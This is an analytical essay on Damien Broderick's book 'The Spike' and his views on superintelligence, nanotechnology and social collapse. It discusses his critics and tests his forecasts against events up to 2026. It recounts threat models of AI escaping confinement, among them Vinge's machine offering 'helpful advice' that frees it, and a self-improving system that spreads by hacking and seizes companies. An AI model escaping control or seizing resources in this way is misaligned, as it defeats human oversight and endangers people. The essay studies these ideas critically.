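# How Damien Broderick weighed the dangers of superintelligence and runaway technology

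## The Spike in 1997: the idea and its first readers

Damien Broderick (1944–2025) was an Australian novelist and science writer. His book *The Spike*, first published in Melbourne in 1997, was an early book-length popular account of the technological singularity, the idea that technology, and above all machine intelligence, will soon change so fast that nobody can foresee what lies beyond. "The Spike" was Broderick's name for that event. He held a doctorate in literary studies, with a dissertation comparing scientific, literary and science-fictional writing. In the obituary *Damien Broderick, April 22, 1944 – April 19, 2025*, Rich Horton (2025) remembered him as a writer of fantasy and crime as well as science fiction, who could be very funny or very dark, and sometimes both at once. The technical ideas in *The Spike*, on which his judgements about danger rest, came from other people, whom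 he read, questioned and argued with by email.

### Good's machine and Vinge's singularity

The oldest of them belongs to the British statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design one better still, and human intelligence would end up far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

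Good's argument gives a reason to expect a second, better machine, but no reason to expect that improvements will come quickly or continue. If each improvement is much harder to find than the last, the explosion fizzles.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction novelist in San Diego, supplied the word "singularity" and a date for it. He used the word in a 1983 opinion piece, comparing the coming transition to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole, according to Popular Science's *Vernor Vinge, influential sci-fi author who warned of AI 'Singularity,' has died*. He set out the idea more fully in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. Vinge saw four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, very close links between people and machines, and biological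 improvement of the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

He bases his argument about speed on an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, because each variation has to be tested in the real world. Humans can run "what if" trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials much faster still would be about as far ahead of humans as humans are ahead of animals.

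Vinge was also gloomier than Good about control. He argued that a machine of the kind Good described would be no more a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He thought confinement would fail because a machine that thought a million times faster than its captors would have years to devise "helpful advice" that happened to free it. Built-in rules would fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine weaker, and competitors would build the stronger one. A legal ban would only ensure that someone else built it first. Vinge named human extinction as one possible outcome, and perhaps not the most frightening, though he thought people still had some freedom to set the initial conditions.

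### A curve that leaves the page

Broderick acknowledged his debt to Vinge in a mailing-list post, *Re: Singularity in the newspapers*, where he gave Vinge's opening lines as a fair summary of his own starting point. He claimed one image for himself, the curve that rips through the top of the graph paper.

The image marks a real difference of emphasis. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence is the essence of the singularity, and without it there would only be a glut of technical riches. Broderick made more of the shape of technical progress as a whole, and he expected the rate of change itself to head towards the vertical. A chunk of the 1997 book that he posted online, Broderick (1997), in *STINE*, describes an asymptote as a curve that climbs ever more steeply until it runs almost straight up the page and off to infinity. (Strictly, the asymptote is the vertical line that the curve approaches.)

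An ordinary exponential curve never approaches a vertical line. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, the graph gets very steep, but its value on any given date is finite. For a curve to approach a vertical line, the doubling time has to shrink. Suppose the first doubling takes eighteen months, the second nine, the third four and a half, and so on. Then all the doublings, however many, fit inside three years. In *Excerpts from The Spike*, Broderick (2001) quotes at length Dan Clemmensen, a systems expert who expected roughly this kind of change, from exponential to "hyper-exponential". Clemmensen added that this would not be a true mathematical singularity, but that progress would be so rapid that the difference would not matter.

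No single technology can supply such a curve, because each one's progress follows an S shape, starting slowly, rising steeply and then levelling off. A speaker in the *Information Technology Symposium* (2000) gave the standard example. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further. Then came the transistor, a different kind of device with its own curve. When enough of these S-curves follow one another, the overall line keeps climbing even though each curve flattens.

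Vinge made this point before Broderick, too. Broderick reports that Vinge told a meeting of computing professionals in February 1995 that successful technologies are usually "a superposition of saturating curves". In October 1997, a list member named Hal predicted that computing would hit "a big wall" within ten years. Broderick (1997) defended the point in his reply, *Re: The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario*, by posting two pages of the book in which the roboticist Hans Moravec explains why chip engineers tend to be pessimistic. They see every problem with the current method and have no time for the rival methods still in laboratories, which have no chance while the current method keeps improving. When ultraviolet light can no longer etch finer circuits, X-rays and electron beams can replace it. Moravec put personal computers at 10 million instructions per second in 1993 and over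 100 million in 1997, a doubling about every fourteen months. Broderick himself commented briefly that every curve saturates and that the idea of new ones taking up the slack "seems plausible to me".

That claim is too modest to explain the vertical line. A relay of S-curves can keep exponential growth going, but it doesn't shorten the doubling times. For that, Broderick has to return to Good's loop, in which a machine of human ability takes over its own development. Someone could accept that the S-curves will carry technology as far as that machine, but reject the claim that the machine will then make growth faster than exponential.

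Broderick knew how badly trend curves can mislead. In the same 1997 passage he makes fun of G. Harry Stine, a science fiction writer who in 1961 had projected vehicles with near-infinite speed by 1982 and, by 1981, a single person controlling as much energy as the sun produces. Broderick called Stine's curves "totally bogus" because they joined four or five unrelated histories. Athletes break records every year, but it does not follow that someone will one day run a mile in a tenth of a second. Broderick's reason for trusting the Spike anyway is thin in that passage. He says that plenty of trends are under way and will not stop before they have permanently changed the world.

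He was franker in the 2001 edition, where he called the extension of any curve into the future "nothing but guesswork and faith". He also proposed a ten-point scale of "bogosity", with flat-earth theory at 10 and evolution at 0, and gave the supposed curve towards superhuman minds a provisional 5. He was less sceptical of Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer power, and cited as evidence the growth of the largest known prime number from 79 digits in 1951 to 378,632 in 1996 and more than two million by June 1999. But the later records came from a project that pooled volunteers' computers, so they reflect the number of machines as well as their speed.

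### The three technologies

*The Spike* relies on three technologies. The first is artificial intelligence at or above the human level. Broderick based his estimate of when it would arrive on how much computing a brain does. If machines a hundred or a thousand times better than those of the mid-1990s could match the brain, human-level AI would arrive between 2005 and 2030. If the important computing happens inside individual cells, the machines would need about a million times the power and would take longer to arrive. The physicist Roger Penrose held that the mind depends on undiscovered physics that no ordinary computer can imitate. Broderick repeated Vinge's retort that if the trick is physical, engineers can learn it, and the interesting question is what they, or the machine, will build five months later.

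The second, molecular nanotechnology, is a proposal that the engineer Eric Drexler made famous in the 1980s. Machines the size of molecules would put atoms in place one at a time to assemble goods from cheap raw materials. Broderick called this "minting". He imagined that, once the technology was fully developed, a household device could make teacups or cars on demand.

Uploading means copying a human mind into a computer. This would require recording the brain's structure in enough detail for a computer to run it as a program, which would then think and remember as the person did. Broderick worried about whether the result would be the same person or only a good likeness. The three technologies depend on one another to some degree. He thought advanced AI might well need nanotechnology first, or else a complete command of biology from DNA upward.

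### Why the future goes dark

Broderick wrote that at the edge of the singularity the future starts to go "completely opaque". Forecasters extend what they already know, but once a superhuman machine directs research, the discoveries that shape the world are ones no human has made and perhaps none could follow. Even before that point, Broderick argued, trends grow less reliable the further anyone projects them, since nobody can guess what a physicist will come up with in ten years, let alone forty.

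Clemmensen also made an argument about timing, which Broderick found persuasive. If progress is exponential or faster, most of the change that brings on the singularity happens in the year just before it, so a forecast made a decade ahead has almost no evidence to draw on. The arithmetic partly supports this. With a doubling every eighteen months, the last year accounts for a little over a third of the final level, so growth would have to be faster for that year to account for most of it. But ten years before the end, the level is only about one per cent of its final value. Clemmensen still set a deadline of 1 May 2006. Broderick called the dating preposterous, and his own enterprise "both quixotic and impossible".

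An ordinary risk assessment starts from a list of things that could go wrong, but the future past the Spike is too opaque for anyone to write that list. Broderick drew this conclusion himself in an essay written after the Fukushima reactor accident of 2011, saying that the singularity holds no Chernobyl or Fukushima that people could know about and deplore beforehand. The benefits are unknown too, so the American publisher, Macmillan, had no basis for promising effective immortality and "a dazzlingly transcendent future" in its blurb for *The Spike*.

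Not knowing the details of life after the Spike does not make good and bad outcomes equally likely. Vinge also thought that era was impossible to foresee, but he still thought it could be "pretty bad". Broderick himself did not treat it as entirely unknowable, and went on to list possible futures. People could also describe in advance the dangers that might arise before the Spike.

### Two editions and their reviewers

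*The Spike* exists in two English versions. AustLit's catalogue record lists the first as *The Spike: Accelerating into the Unimaginable Future*, published by Reed in 1997. The second is a revised American edition, which Tor published in 2001 with the subtitle *How Our Lives Are Being Transformed by Rapidly Advancing Technologies*. A German translation followed in 2003 under a title that means "molecular manufacturing", though nanotechnology is only one of the book's subjects.

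In November 1997, several months after the first edition was published, Broderick (1997) wrote in *THE SPIKE reviewed* that it had received surprisingly few reviews in Australian newspapers or magazines, though he had given many radio interviews. He called two of the reviews "venomous and patronising", one of them by a former chairman of the Commission for the Future, a semi-public think tank. He had answered both in print, somewhat sarcastically. A former politician had just reviewed the book more favourably in the Melbourne *Age*. These descriptions of the reviews are Broderick's own.

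Readers on the mailing lists for transhumanists, people who want technology to carry humans past their biological limits, were much warmer. John K. Clark (1997), in *The Spike*, thought the book was the best popular account of nanotechnology since Drexler's *Engines of Creation* in 1986. Mitchell Porter (1997), in *The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario*, liked its breadth and was glad it recorded the online culture of 1996 and 1997. These readers were hardly neutral, since Broderick belonged to the lists and members had been discussing the singularity there since the previous year, as Clemmensen (1997) explained in a post to the same thread. Even so, a young Eliezer Yudkowsky called it both a fine book and "wrong, of course" in *Review of "The Spike"* (1997).

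The trade press and science fiction magazines reviewed the American edition. Publishers Weekly's review, *THE SPIKE*, found the most enthusiasm in the book. The reviewer described Broderick's answer to whether change has become too rapid for anyone to chart as a "resounding and enthusiastic yes". The reviewer also called the analysis freewheeling and thought the vocabulary might be too specialised for general readers. The review mentions smart paint, frozen bodies awaiting revival and "Santa Claus machines" that can build almost anything, but no dangers.

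Norman Spinrad, a novelist reviewing for *Asimov's Science Fiction*, found the book "generally disturbing". In the passage that Broderick (2001) forwarded to the list in *Norman Spinrad on THE SPIKE*, Spinrad's complaint is about genre and belief, not hostile machines. To him, Broderick seemed to forget that he was writing science-fictional speculation, and he cast Vinge as the prophet of a "little cult". Broderick was annoyed. Spinrad had accused him of misusing the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford's notion of living information, and Broderick (2001) replied in *Re: Norman Spinrad on THE SPIKE* that Benford had told him in person that he meant it seriously. This shows that a scientist backed the idea, but not that it is right.

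Spinrad also suspected that quantum mechanics ruled out nanotechnology, and Tom Easton had a similar doubt. In *Analog*, he called the book's promises "hype" and wrote that atoms may be too "sticky" for tiny gears and motors to work. Don Klemencic (2001), in *The Spike reviewed in Analog*, looked up the magazine article that Easton had cited and found that it dealt with much larger machines made by conventional methods. Broderick (2001), in *Re: The Spike reviewed in Analog*, pointed to bacteria and viruses as an existence proof, and Clark (2001), in *"The Spike" Nanotechnology and Norman Spinrad*, pointed to the tree outside his window. Living things do show that physics allows machinery on that scale, but not that engineers can build a general-purpose assembler for cars and teacups, which was closer to what Easton doubted.

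Susan Stepney, a British computer scientist, reviewed the 1997 edition in September 2001 and called it balanced. She wrote that Broderick was more persuasive than a one-sided enthusiast would have been because he included the arguments against the Spike. She came away thinking the Spike was inevitable and close, and found the prospect mostly exciting, if somewhat frightening. She thought his proposals for preparing were sensible but very unlikely to happen, partly because politicians would take the subject for science fiction. The other reason was that most of the change comes just before the Spike, so preparation looks less urgent than it is until there is hardly any time left.

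## 2000 and 2001: machine minds and the case for going ahead

Broderick condensed the last chapter of the American edition of *The Spike* into a conference paper, *Tearing Toward the Spike* (2000), which sorts possible futures into those with a Spike and those without. He thought official forecasters had been too timid to try this. In the 2001 book, he describes a year-long study in which the United States Air Force consulted about two thousand people over the internet and wrote 3,300 pages about the year 2025. Its six scenarios included a world run by corporations and one dominated by a giant Asian power. He complained that none included a truly discontinuous technology, although the planners had talked to experts on nanotechnology.

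### Futures without a Spike

Broderick described four ways in which the Spike might not happen. A catastrophe such as a nuclear war or an asteroid strike might come first. Life might go on changing slowly, while poorer countries catch up and the world's population levels off. AI might reach the human level and stay there. Evolution has not produced a superintelligent kind of human in the past 100,000 years, so perhaps minds have a limit that engineers would reach too. Finally, the environment might decline badly, as billions more people burn coal and drive cars before cleaner methods are ready.

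He thought all four unlikely, unless some demagogue exploited people's fears to bring one of them about. His reasons vary in strength. His evidence against slow change was the twentieth century, in which some people lived through the whole passage from farming to electronics. His only argument against environmental decline was a hope that cleaner manufacturing would arrive in time. He offered no evidence against catastrophe and set it aside by assuming that humanity survives.

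### Seven routes to one

He then listed seven routes by which the Spike could come:

1. Computers reach human-level intelligence and then improve themselves.
2. Computers linked to people's brains make the people more intelligent.
3. Faster computers and better neuroscience make uploading possible.
4. The internet lets individuals or small groups combine their intelligence.
5. Work on very small machines leads to molecular nanotechnology.
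6. Genetics leads to longer lives, and eventually to enhanced bodies and brains.
7. Somebody sets out deliberately to cause a singularity, as Yudkowsky proposed to do.

Broderick expected that work on one route would usually speed up work on the others. The list is his best evidence that the Spike is close to inevitable, because a government that blocked one route would leave six open. But several of the routes need computing power to keep growing, so all of those would close if that growth stopped.

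### How a machine might take off

The self-improving machine is the most worrying route because it leaves people the least time to correct a mistake. Broderick took the details from Yudkowsky, who was then about twenty and wanted to write a "seed AI", a program that starts with modest ability and improves its own code.

The argument begins with the fact that a program is a text, which someone could print out and check line by line, however long it is. Nobody can do that with a brain, which grows from genes and chemical signals. A machine that could program as well as a person would therefore be able to read and edit a complete description of its own mind, which no person can do. It would make a change, test it, and go back and try again if the change failed. Each success would make it a better programmer, so the next improvement would be easier. Slow hardware would not stop it for long, because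 it would eventually be able to design faster hardware. On this account, human-level AI could become superintelligence within days or months.

Broderick added that "human-level" would poorly describe such a machine even at the start. He borrowed an example from Yudkowsky, who imagined combining the chess champion Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue, the computer that beat him in 1997. The combined player would have Kasparov's judgement and could check a million moves in a fraction of a second.

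The argument is weak at the same step as Good's, because later improvements may be harder to find. Suppose the first rewrite takes thirty days and every rewrite doubles the machine's speed. If each improvement needs the same amount of work, the times keep halving and the whole series is over within sixty days. If each improvement needs three times as much work as the one before, the rewrites take thirty days, then forty-five, then sixty-seven, and the tenth takes more than three years. The machine would still improve, but over years rather than days or months. Broderick gave no evidence about how fast the work gets harder. He wrote that it didn't matter much whether Yudkowsky's plans survived expert scrutiny, since they served as a model of the process. That is fair for an illustration, but the estimate of days or months depends on those details.

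Broderick used the argument against some well-known forecasts that put human-level AI in 2039 and radical change only in 2099, because a machine able to improve itself would not stay idle for sixty years. Moravec expected humanlike machines by about 2039, while the 2099 date comes from the sketch of that year at the end of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil's own gap was even longer, since he expected machines to pass as human in conversation by 2029. A defender of some gap could answer that new medicines and factories also need experiments and construction, and that a faster mind has to wait for those as people do. Such delays could turn months into years, but they hardly account for a gap of sixty or seventy years.

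### His dates, and AI in December 2026

In 2000, Broderick forecast a visible run-up within ten or twenty years and upheaval by 2030, or 2050 at the latest. Eckersley (2001), in *The end of the world (as we know it)*, reports the same dates of 2030 and 2050 from Broderick's talk at a futures conference in Perth in May 2000. The opening pages of Broderick's book, reproduced by the bookseller ValoreBooks, first put the Spike at around 2050 or perhaps 2030, and then at some time between 2030 and 2100. The second range includes the 2099 date that he found so implausible.

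In December 2026 the run-up is clear, though it came a little late. His twenty years ended in 2020, and most people noticed the change only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, which is the start of the loop he described. Anthropic (October 2026), in "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT", reported that one of its internal models had found, with no human input, the core of an algorithm refuting a central hypothesis of computer science. Yet machines that can do expert work in programming and mathematics have not far surpassed their makers within days or months. Epoch AI (October 2026), in "New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months", estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.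 Today's models also differ from the machine in Broderick's argument. They consist mostly of billions of numbers set by training, which neither an engineer nor the model can read and edit like a program. Nobody has built the general-purpose molecular assembler that he expected to arrive alongside AI. His dates for the upheaval itself, 2030 and 2050, are still to come.

### Clemmensen's student

The 2001 book also includes a takeoff scenario in which a person stays in charge. It comes from Dan Clemmensen, the systems expert who expected progress to become "hyper-exponential". He thought the internet might become like very cold water, which a single seed crystal can turn to ice. The seed would be a piece of software, possibly quite an ordinary one.

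In the scenario Broderick quotes, a graduate student is programming at two in the morning when he should be studying for an English exam. He connects a program that helps people make decisions to a graphical display and a database of knowledge about software, left over from a class assignment. He first has the system improve itself, and it works. He installs the better version and uses it to improve the operating system, and then his hacking program. Next he takes over the workstations in his dormitory and spreads the system across them. By about four o'clock he is breaking into the campus network and then the web, and he probably raids CYC, a large database of everyday knowledge, to extend his own database. By six his system is running on the whole web. By the end of the trading day he controls a collection of companies on the New York Stock Exchange.

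Broderick said this looks less like a superintelligent machine than an ordinary person with a powerful tool. Clemmensen called it a collaboration between human and computer, and defined intelligence narrowly, as the ability to design and build better hardware and software. By that definition, the student's system surpasses human intelligence by breakfast. Clemmensen also expected that, soon afterwards, everything knowable would be known and everything physically possible would be achievable. Broderick followed that claim with Drexler's warning that nanotechnology would attract "flaky thinkers".

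Robin Hanson, an economist, called the scenario "wishful thinking" and pointed out that computers had been joining the internet for years without anything taking off. Others said that firewalls would keep the student out of most machines. Hanson's evidence counts against the idea that more connections alone would be enough, and less against Clemmensen's suggestion that the missing part might be a particular piece of software. But Broderick defended the scenario by saying that the right mix of people, software and connections might still come together someday, "perhaps tomorrow", a claim that no number of uneventful years could refute.

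Clemmensen called this his "SuperIntelligence Dream", and Broderick acknowledged that doubters might call it a nightmare. The student steals the use of other people's computers and buys up companies before anyone can respond. His motives are easy to understand, but the danger is that nobody can stop him. Spreading the power more widely would not necessarily help. Broderick ended the passage with Vinge's remark that even the egalitarian version, in which the internet wakes up together with all of humanity, could be seen as a nightmare.

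### What the Powers might do

In *Tearing Toward the Spike*, the machines have motives of their own. Broderick used the word Powers for superintelligent beings whose purposes humans cannot guess. They might recycle the atoms in human bodies for their own ends, or rise to some higher form of existence and either take people with them or leave humanity in a peaceful backwater. He also thought that people might live forever, die horribly, or crowd into computers as uploads, and that something much stranger might happen.

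Later writers on AI would take the recycled atoms outcome most seriously. It requires only a Power that wants material and doesn't care where it comes from, not one that hates humans. The backwater outcome requires a Power that either cares a little about humans or has no use for the Earth. Which kind of Power emerged would presumably depend on how people built the first machine and what goals they gave it. Broderick didn't explain what would produce one outcome rather than another, and he put no probability on any of them.

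Broderick gave his readers no figure for the risk, but other people were offering numbers. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy quoted the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that the risk of human extinction was at least 30 per cent. Joy also quoted Kurzweil, who gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through" and admitted that people had always accused him of being an optimist. Both figures are little more than considered guesses, and neither is about machine minds alone. But anyone who accepted them would need a very large benefit to justify going ahead, and would know roughly how large.

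### The answer to Bill Joy

Joy was the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer company, and his essay appeared in the magazine *Wired* in April 2000. He mainly feared things that copy themselves, because one engineered germ or tiny robot can become many, while a bomb goes off only once. Nuclear weapons had needed rare materials and closely guarded information, but the new technologies might need only knowledge. That would put mass destruction within reach of a small group or even one person.

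Joy also worried about intelligent machines. A passage in Kurzweil's book had shaken him, and it turned out to be by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. It describes people handing more and more decisions to machines because the machines decide better. Eventually society becomes so complicated that switching the machines off would amount to suicide. People could lose control this way without a sudden takeoff or a machine that wanted power.

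His remedy was relinquishment, which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the search for certain kinds of knowledge. He rejected defensive shields because he thought they would be as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop. As precedents, he cited the United States' decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries, and the treaties that followed. He admitted that policing would be harder this time, since companies were developing the new technologies for ordinary markets. Inspectors would have to intrude on privacy and trade secrets, and scientists would need the courage to report one another.

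When Joy appeared on Australian television that April, Broderick wrote to the mailing list about Joy's suit, haircut and calm delivery. He grumbled that the same programme had declined to interview him when *The Spike* came out. In the paper he took Joy more seriously, writing that Joy is "right to be concerned" but that "the risks are worth taking".

That verdict rests on four reasons: the Spike is nearly inevitable, suppression is dangerous, the new technologies will bring prosperity, and they will bring longer life. Broderick used his seven routes to argue for the first. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, likewise told Joy that the technologies were inevitable, and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Inevitability is a good reason to prepare, but it does not show that the risks are worth taking. If the Spike will come whatever people do, they have no choice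 about it, and it could still be a disaster.

Broderick distrusted suppression but gave little argument for his view. He pictured a demagogue whipping up fear, and security states that imprison or kill inventors, but he didn't ask whether a milder policy could work. The philosopher Max More did argue the point, in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). More wrote that six billion people would never all agree to give up technologies that offered them wealth, medicine and military strength, and that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect. He argued that if the responsible countries alone held back, they would disarm themselves and leave the technology to the rest.

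Joy's precedent is a partial answer to this, because it shows that a powerful country can give up a whole class of weapon. But the Soviet Union signed the same treaty on biological weapons and kept running a huge secret programme, as More would have predicted. More's case is strong against a worldwide ban on whole fields of research, but weaker against narrower limits, some of which he accepted himself, such as designing nanomachines that stop working when they run out of an uncommon ingredient.

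Broderick assumed prosperity too. If molecular nanotechnology worked as Drexler described, goods would be very cheap, but that doesn't settle who would own the machines or whether people would live to enjoy the goods. He never weighed the gain in wealth against the chance of losing everything.

### Longer life and a personal deadline

Longer life was the reason Broderick cared about most, and he was open about his stake in it. He hoped that by about 2025, when he would be in his early eighties, medicine could extend his life. In a 1999 radio interview, which Koval reprints in *Vale Damien Broderick, Australian SF writer, thinker and futurist*, he said he was probably about twelve when he began to think it a terrible shame that people grew old and wore out. He could feel his own memory getting worse. He thought the end of ageing was becoming likely within his lifetime, but when Koval bet that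 neither of them would live to benefit, he answered that they would "fall off the twig too soon, damn it". He died on 19 April 2025, three days before his eighty-first birthday.

If a cure for ageing is on the way, delaying it means that more people die. More called ageing and death a "serial extinction" of humanity, one person at a time. He was answering an essay in which Joy had warned that nobody should pursue near immortality without counting the added risk of extinction. The two concerns can be roughly compared. Around 2000, a little over fifty million people died each year, out of about six billion, while each percentage point of extinction risk meant an expected loss of sixty million living people. Even if the Spike would end all ordinary deaths at once, a year's delay that removed one point of risk would therefore be expected to save slightly more of the people then alive than would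 die because of it, before counting future generations. If the year removed five points, the choice to delay would be easy. But Broderick was fifty-six and hoped for treatment by 2025, so several such years might determine whether he lived or died, and his own interests favoured speed more than humanity's did.

More went further, arguing that relinquishment might be the wrong choice for people who valued knowledge and progress enough, even if it improved the odds of survival. That view does not depend on the risks being small. Broderick's verdict sounds more like a judgement about the odds, so he needed some estimate of them.

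Broderick called for a "think-ahead program" to prepare for what was coming. He accepted that moratoriums on research might delay the Spike, but he did not expect them to prevent it. In the radio interview he had also said that people could shape how the new technologies developed and choose which ones to fund. This is hard to reconcile with a nearly inevitable Spike, unless people can influence what kind of Spike they get. If they can, a moratorium of a few years could give researchers time to find out what makes a Power leave people alone, and his think-ahead program would have been an obvious place to do that work. Joy and More both overlooked this use of a moratorium in arguing about permanent bans.

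## 2000 to 2006: weapons, accidents and social collapse

Broderick discussed in both the 2000 paper and the 2001 book how molecular nanotechnology could kill a great many people without a superintelligent machine, although he was not sure the technology would arrive soon. In the book he admitted that many scientists found near-term nanotechnology hardly more believable than parapsychology. He called himself "agnostic" and gave both nanotechnology and parapsychology a 5 on his scale of bogosity.

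### Runaway machines and deliberate weapons

The best-known accident is grey goo, in which self-copying nanomachines escape and turn their surroundings into more nanomachines. The nanotechnology theorist Robert Freitas, in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, preferred the name "global ecophagy", the eating of the living world. To use invented numbers, if one machine weighed a billionth of a gram and copied itself every hour, after ninety hours its descendants would weigh about a million billion kilograms, roughly the dry weight of all life on Earth. A day earlier they would weigh only about 74,000 tonnes, as much as a loaded cargo ship. Real machines could not keep up that pace, because they would run short of energy and raw materials, but the example shows how late the warning might come.

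Broderick considered "police" nanomachines that would stop runaway ones. They would have to be in place almost everywhere beforehand. They might also have to copy themselves to keep up, in which case a fault in them would be as dangerous as the original accident. Joy had rejected defensive shields for much the same reason.

Drexler came to think people worried too much about grey goo. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) wrote that he and a colleague, Chris Phoenix, had described a simpler and more efficient molecular factory without self-replicating machines. If they were right, manufacturers have no reason to build machines that could replicate out of control, which makes an accident less likely but does nothing to prevent an attack. Drexler complained that the fear had distracted people from strategic competition over the technology. He had an interest in calming the public,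 since the fear was hurting his field, but his engineering argument doesn't depend on his motives.

Broderick also feared attacks. He mentioned germs tailored to do harm, which would require better genetics but no molecular factory, and he pictured "crackpots or statesmen" using the new weapons. These two groups call for opposite precautions, because keeping a weapon from crackpots usually means leaving it with statesmen.

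### Who would own the machines

In 2000 Broderick considered four ways of owning the technology, and the same difficulty affects them all. A government might keep it as a military secret. Only a few rulers and generals could then misuse it, but their citizens would have no means of resisting them. Broderick thought secrecy could lead to a new balance of terror, more fragmented than that of the Cold War. Fragmentation makes deterrence harder. Two superpowers could count each other's missiles and would usually know who had fired, but twenty governments with hidden workshops could do neither, so an attacker might hope to escape blame.

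Licensed corporations might run the machines instead, under strict rules like those for dangerous drugs or nuclear materials. Careless managers could still cause an accident, and illegal producers could set up, as they do with drugs. The owner and staff of a local plant, perhaps the size of a used-car yard, would have access to the technology, and so would anyone who could bribe or rob them. Inspectors would have thousands of sites to watch.

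With a machine in every household, anybody could misuse one. Broderick hoped that each machine would contain an AI, as intelligent as a person but not conscious, to guard against this, though he thought people would be lucky to get one. The safeguard assumes that engineers already know how to control a human-level AI, and a single flaw in the AI's program would leave every machine that ran it open to misuse. He was blunter in *Nanofactories, Gang Wars, and “Feelies”* (2006), a short piece for The Futurist, where he wrote that the gap between rich and poor would narrow only if people could stop portable factories from supplying lethal weapons to "any child or psychopath".

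### Would the poor gain?

In 2000, Broderick expected the rich to get richer first and the poor to follow. He thought the rich might share the machines out of kindness or prudence. He also argued that a knowledge economy, like open-source software, does better when more people invent things and find mistakes. He doubted that anyone could keep the machines from the poor for long, since information travels freely and material goods would be cheap to make.

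The argument from knowledge fits badly with the rest of his forecast. If human-level AI arrives at about the same time as nanotechnology, the owners of the machines will not need more human inventors. His claim that nobody could withhold the technology from the poor is stronger, but it also implies that nobody could keep it from a psychopath who wants to make weapons.

In June 2002, a list member named Anders also objected that hunger in badly governed places comes from a lack of law and human rights, and that local thugs would welcome self-copying technology as a way of making weapons. Broderick did not dispute this. He replied by again recommending Damon Knight's "scary" 1959 novel *A for Anything*, about a machine that copies goods quickly and cheaply.

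### Hanson's crowded computers

For cheap production to raise living standards, the supply of goods must also grow faster than the population. Robin Hanson, the economist who had dismissed Clemmensen's takeoff scenario, argued that uploading could prevent this. Broderick (2004), in *Racing toward the spike*, quotes Hanson's argument that people would make so many cheap copies of themselves that the typical copy would earn little more than "subsistence".

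An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an uploaded programmer costs $1,000 a year to run, and customers spend $50 million a year on programming. With 1,000 copies at work, each earns $50,000, so one more copy would earn almost $49,000 more than it costs. At 10,000 copies, each earns $5,000, and copying is still profitable. At 50,000 copies, each earns $1,000, which only covers its running cost, so there is no more profit in copying. If customers doubled their spending, there would soon be 100,000 copies, each still earning $1,000. Even if most programmers refused to copy themselves, one who was willing could supply the whole market.

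Hanson added that people who limited their copying could turn a modest sum into a fortune. Savings of $100,000 growing by 20 per cent a year would be worth about $3.8 million after twenty years. A person who had made no copies would be rich, while a thousand copies sharing the same money would have $3,800 each, so great wealth could exist alongside mass poverty.

A law against unlimited copying might prevent this, if governments could enforce it wherever there were computers. Broderick questioned whether uploads would remain separate workers at all, since they might rewrite themselves and link up with one another or with AIs. He thought this looked likely to cause a Spike, which he guessed might come in 2040 or 2050. He did not explain why the linked minds would be any better off.

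### Knight's Gismo and the small tyrannies

Broderick (2006) focused on social collapse in *Cultural Dominants and Differential MNT Uptake*, an essay published in a nanotechnology journal that March. He asked whether civil societies could absorb molecular nanotechnology (MNT) without breaking up, almost at once, into tiny states where the main currency was direct power over other people. He found that prospect "more worrying than crazed individuals or sectarian terrorists".

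Broderick took his picture of social collapse from Damon Knight's novel *A for Anything*. In the novel, a device called the Gismo duplicates anything placed in its field, including people and other Gismos. It needs only batteries, and it can store an object as a lump of "quasi-matter" to copy later. As Gismos spread, ordinary society collapses. Martial law fails, and brutal and cunning men acquire slaves, whom they copy when the old ones wear out. Within fifty years America is a feudal society in which nobody sees any point in inventing things.

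The reasoning is probably that a machine able to make any object makes wages useless, so nobody has to work for pay. Some people still want servants, so they use force. Broderick conceded that the Gismo breaks the known laws of physics, but insisted that real matter compilers would make the worse consequences feasible. Yet a nanofactory would differ from the Gismo in ways that affect the outcome, since it would need feedstock, which a government could ration, and would not copy slaves. Land and other people's willing company would stay scarce, so people would still have some reason to trade. Knight's story shows one way plenty could lead to tyranny, but it is not evidence of how likely that is.

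Broderick also drew two conflicting lessons from the story. In his summary of the plot, collapse follows when everybody gets a Gismo. Later in the essay, he warned that resistance to the free distribution of nanotechnology might push societies back towards more primitive ways of living. The first lesson is a reason to control the technology and the second is a reason to distribute it freely, but he didn't say which danger was greater.

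In *The Futurist* that spring, he gave a different cause for the violence. Well-fed young men with nothing to strive for might form gangs and kill one another for local status. He based this on a general view of male primates. He considered drugging or entertaining the men into peace, and called that "a sickening prospect". The low murder rates of rich countries with generous welfare suggest that comfort alone does not lead to such killing, though people in those countries cannot print enough guns to arm a whole gang.

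### Three kinds of society and a theory of cycles

Broderick wondered whether other societies would cope better than rich, individualist ones. People under an authoritarian government might be too cowed to riot. Poorer societies might refuse the machines, or share them out within a community or tribe in ways unfamiliar to the West. He then guessed how three types of society would respond:

- Security-minded ("Guardian") societies would put the factories under strong central command and control who received their goods.
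- Commercial societies would use state power and big companies' money to restrict the technology or take it over.
- Information-sharing societies would spread it widely, perhaps to the whole world, and resist copyright and corporate ownership. Even there, he expected powerful people to seek restrictions for profit or public safety.

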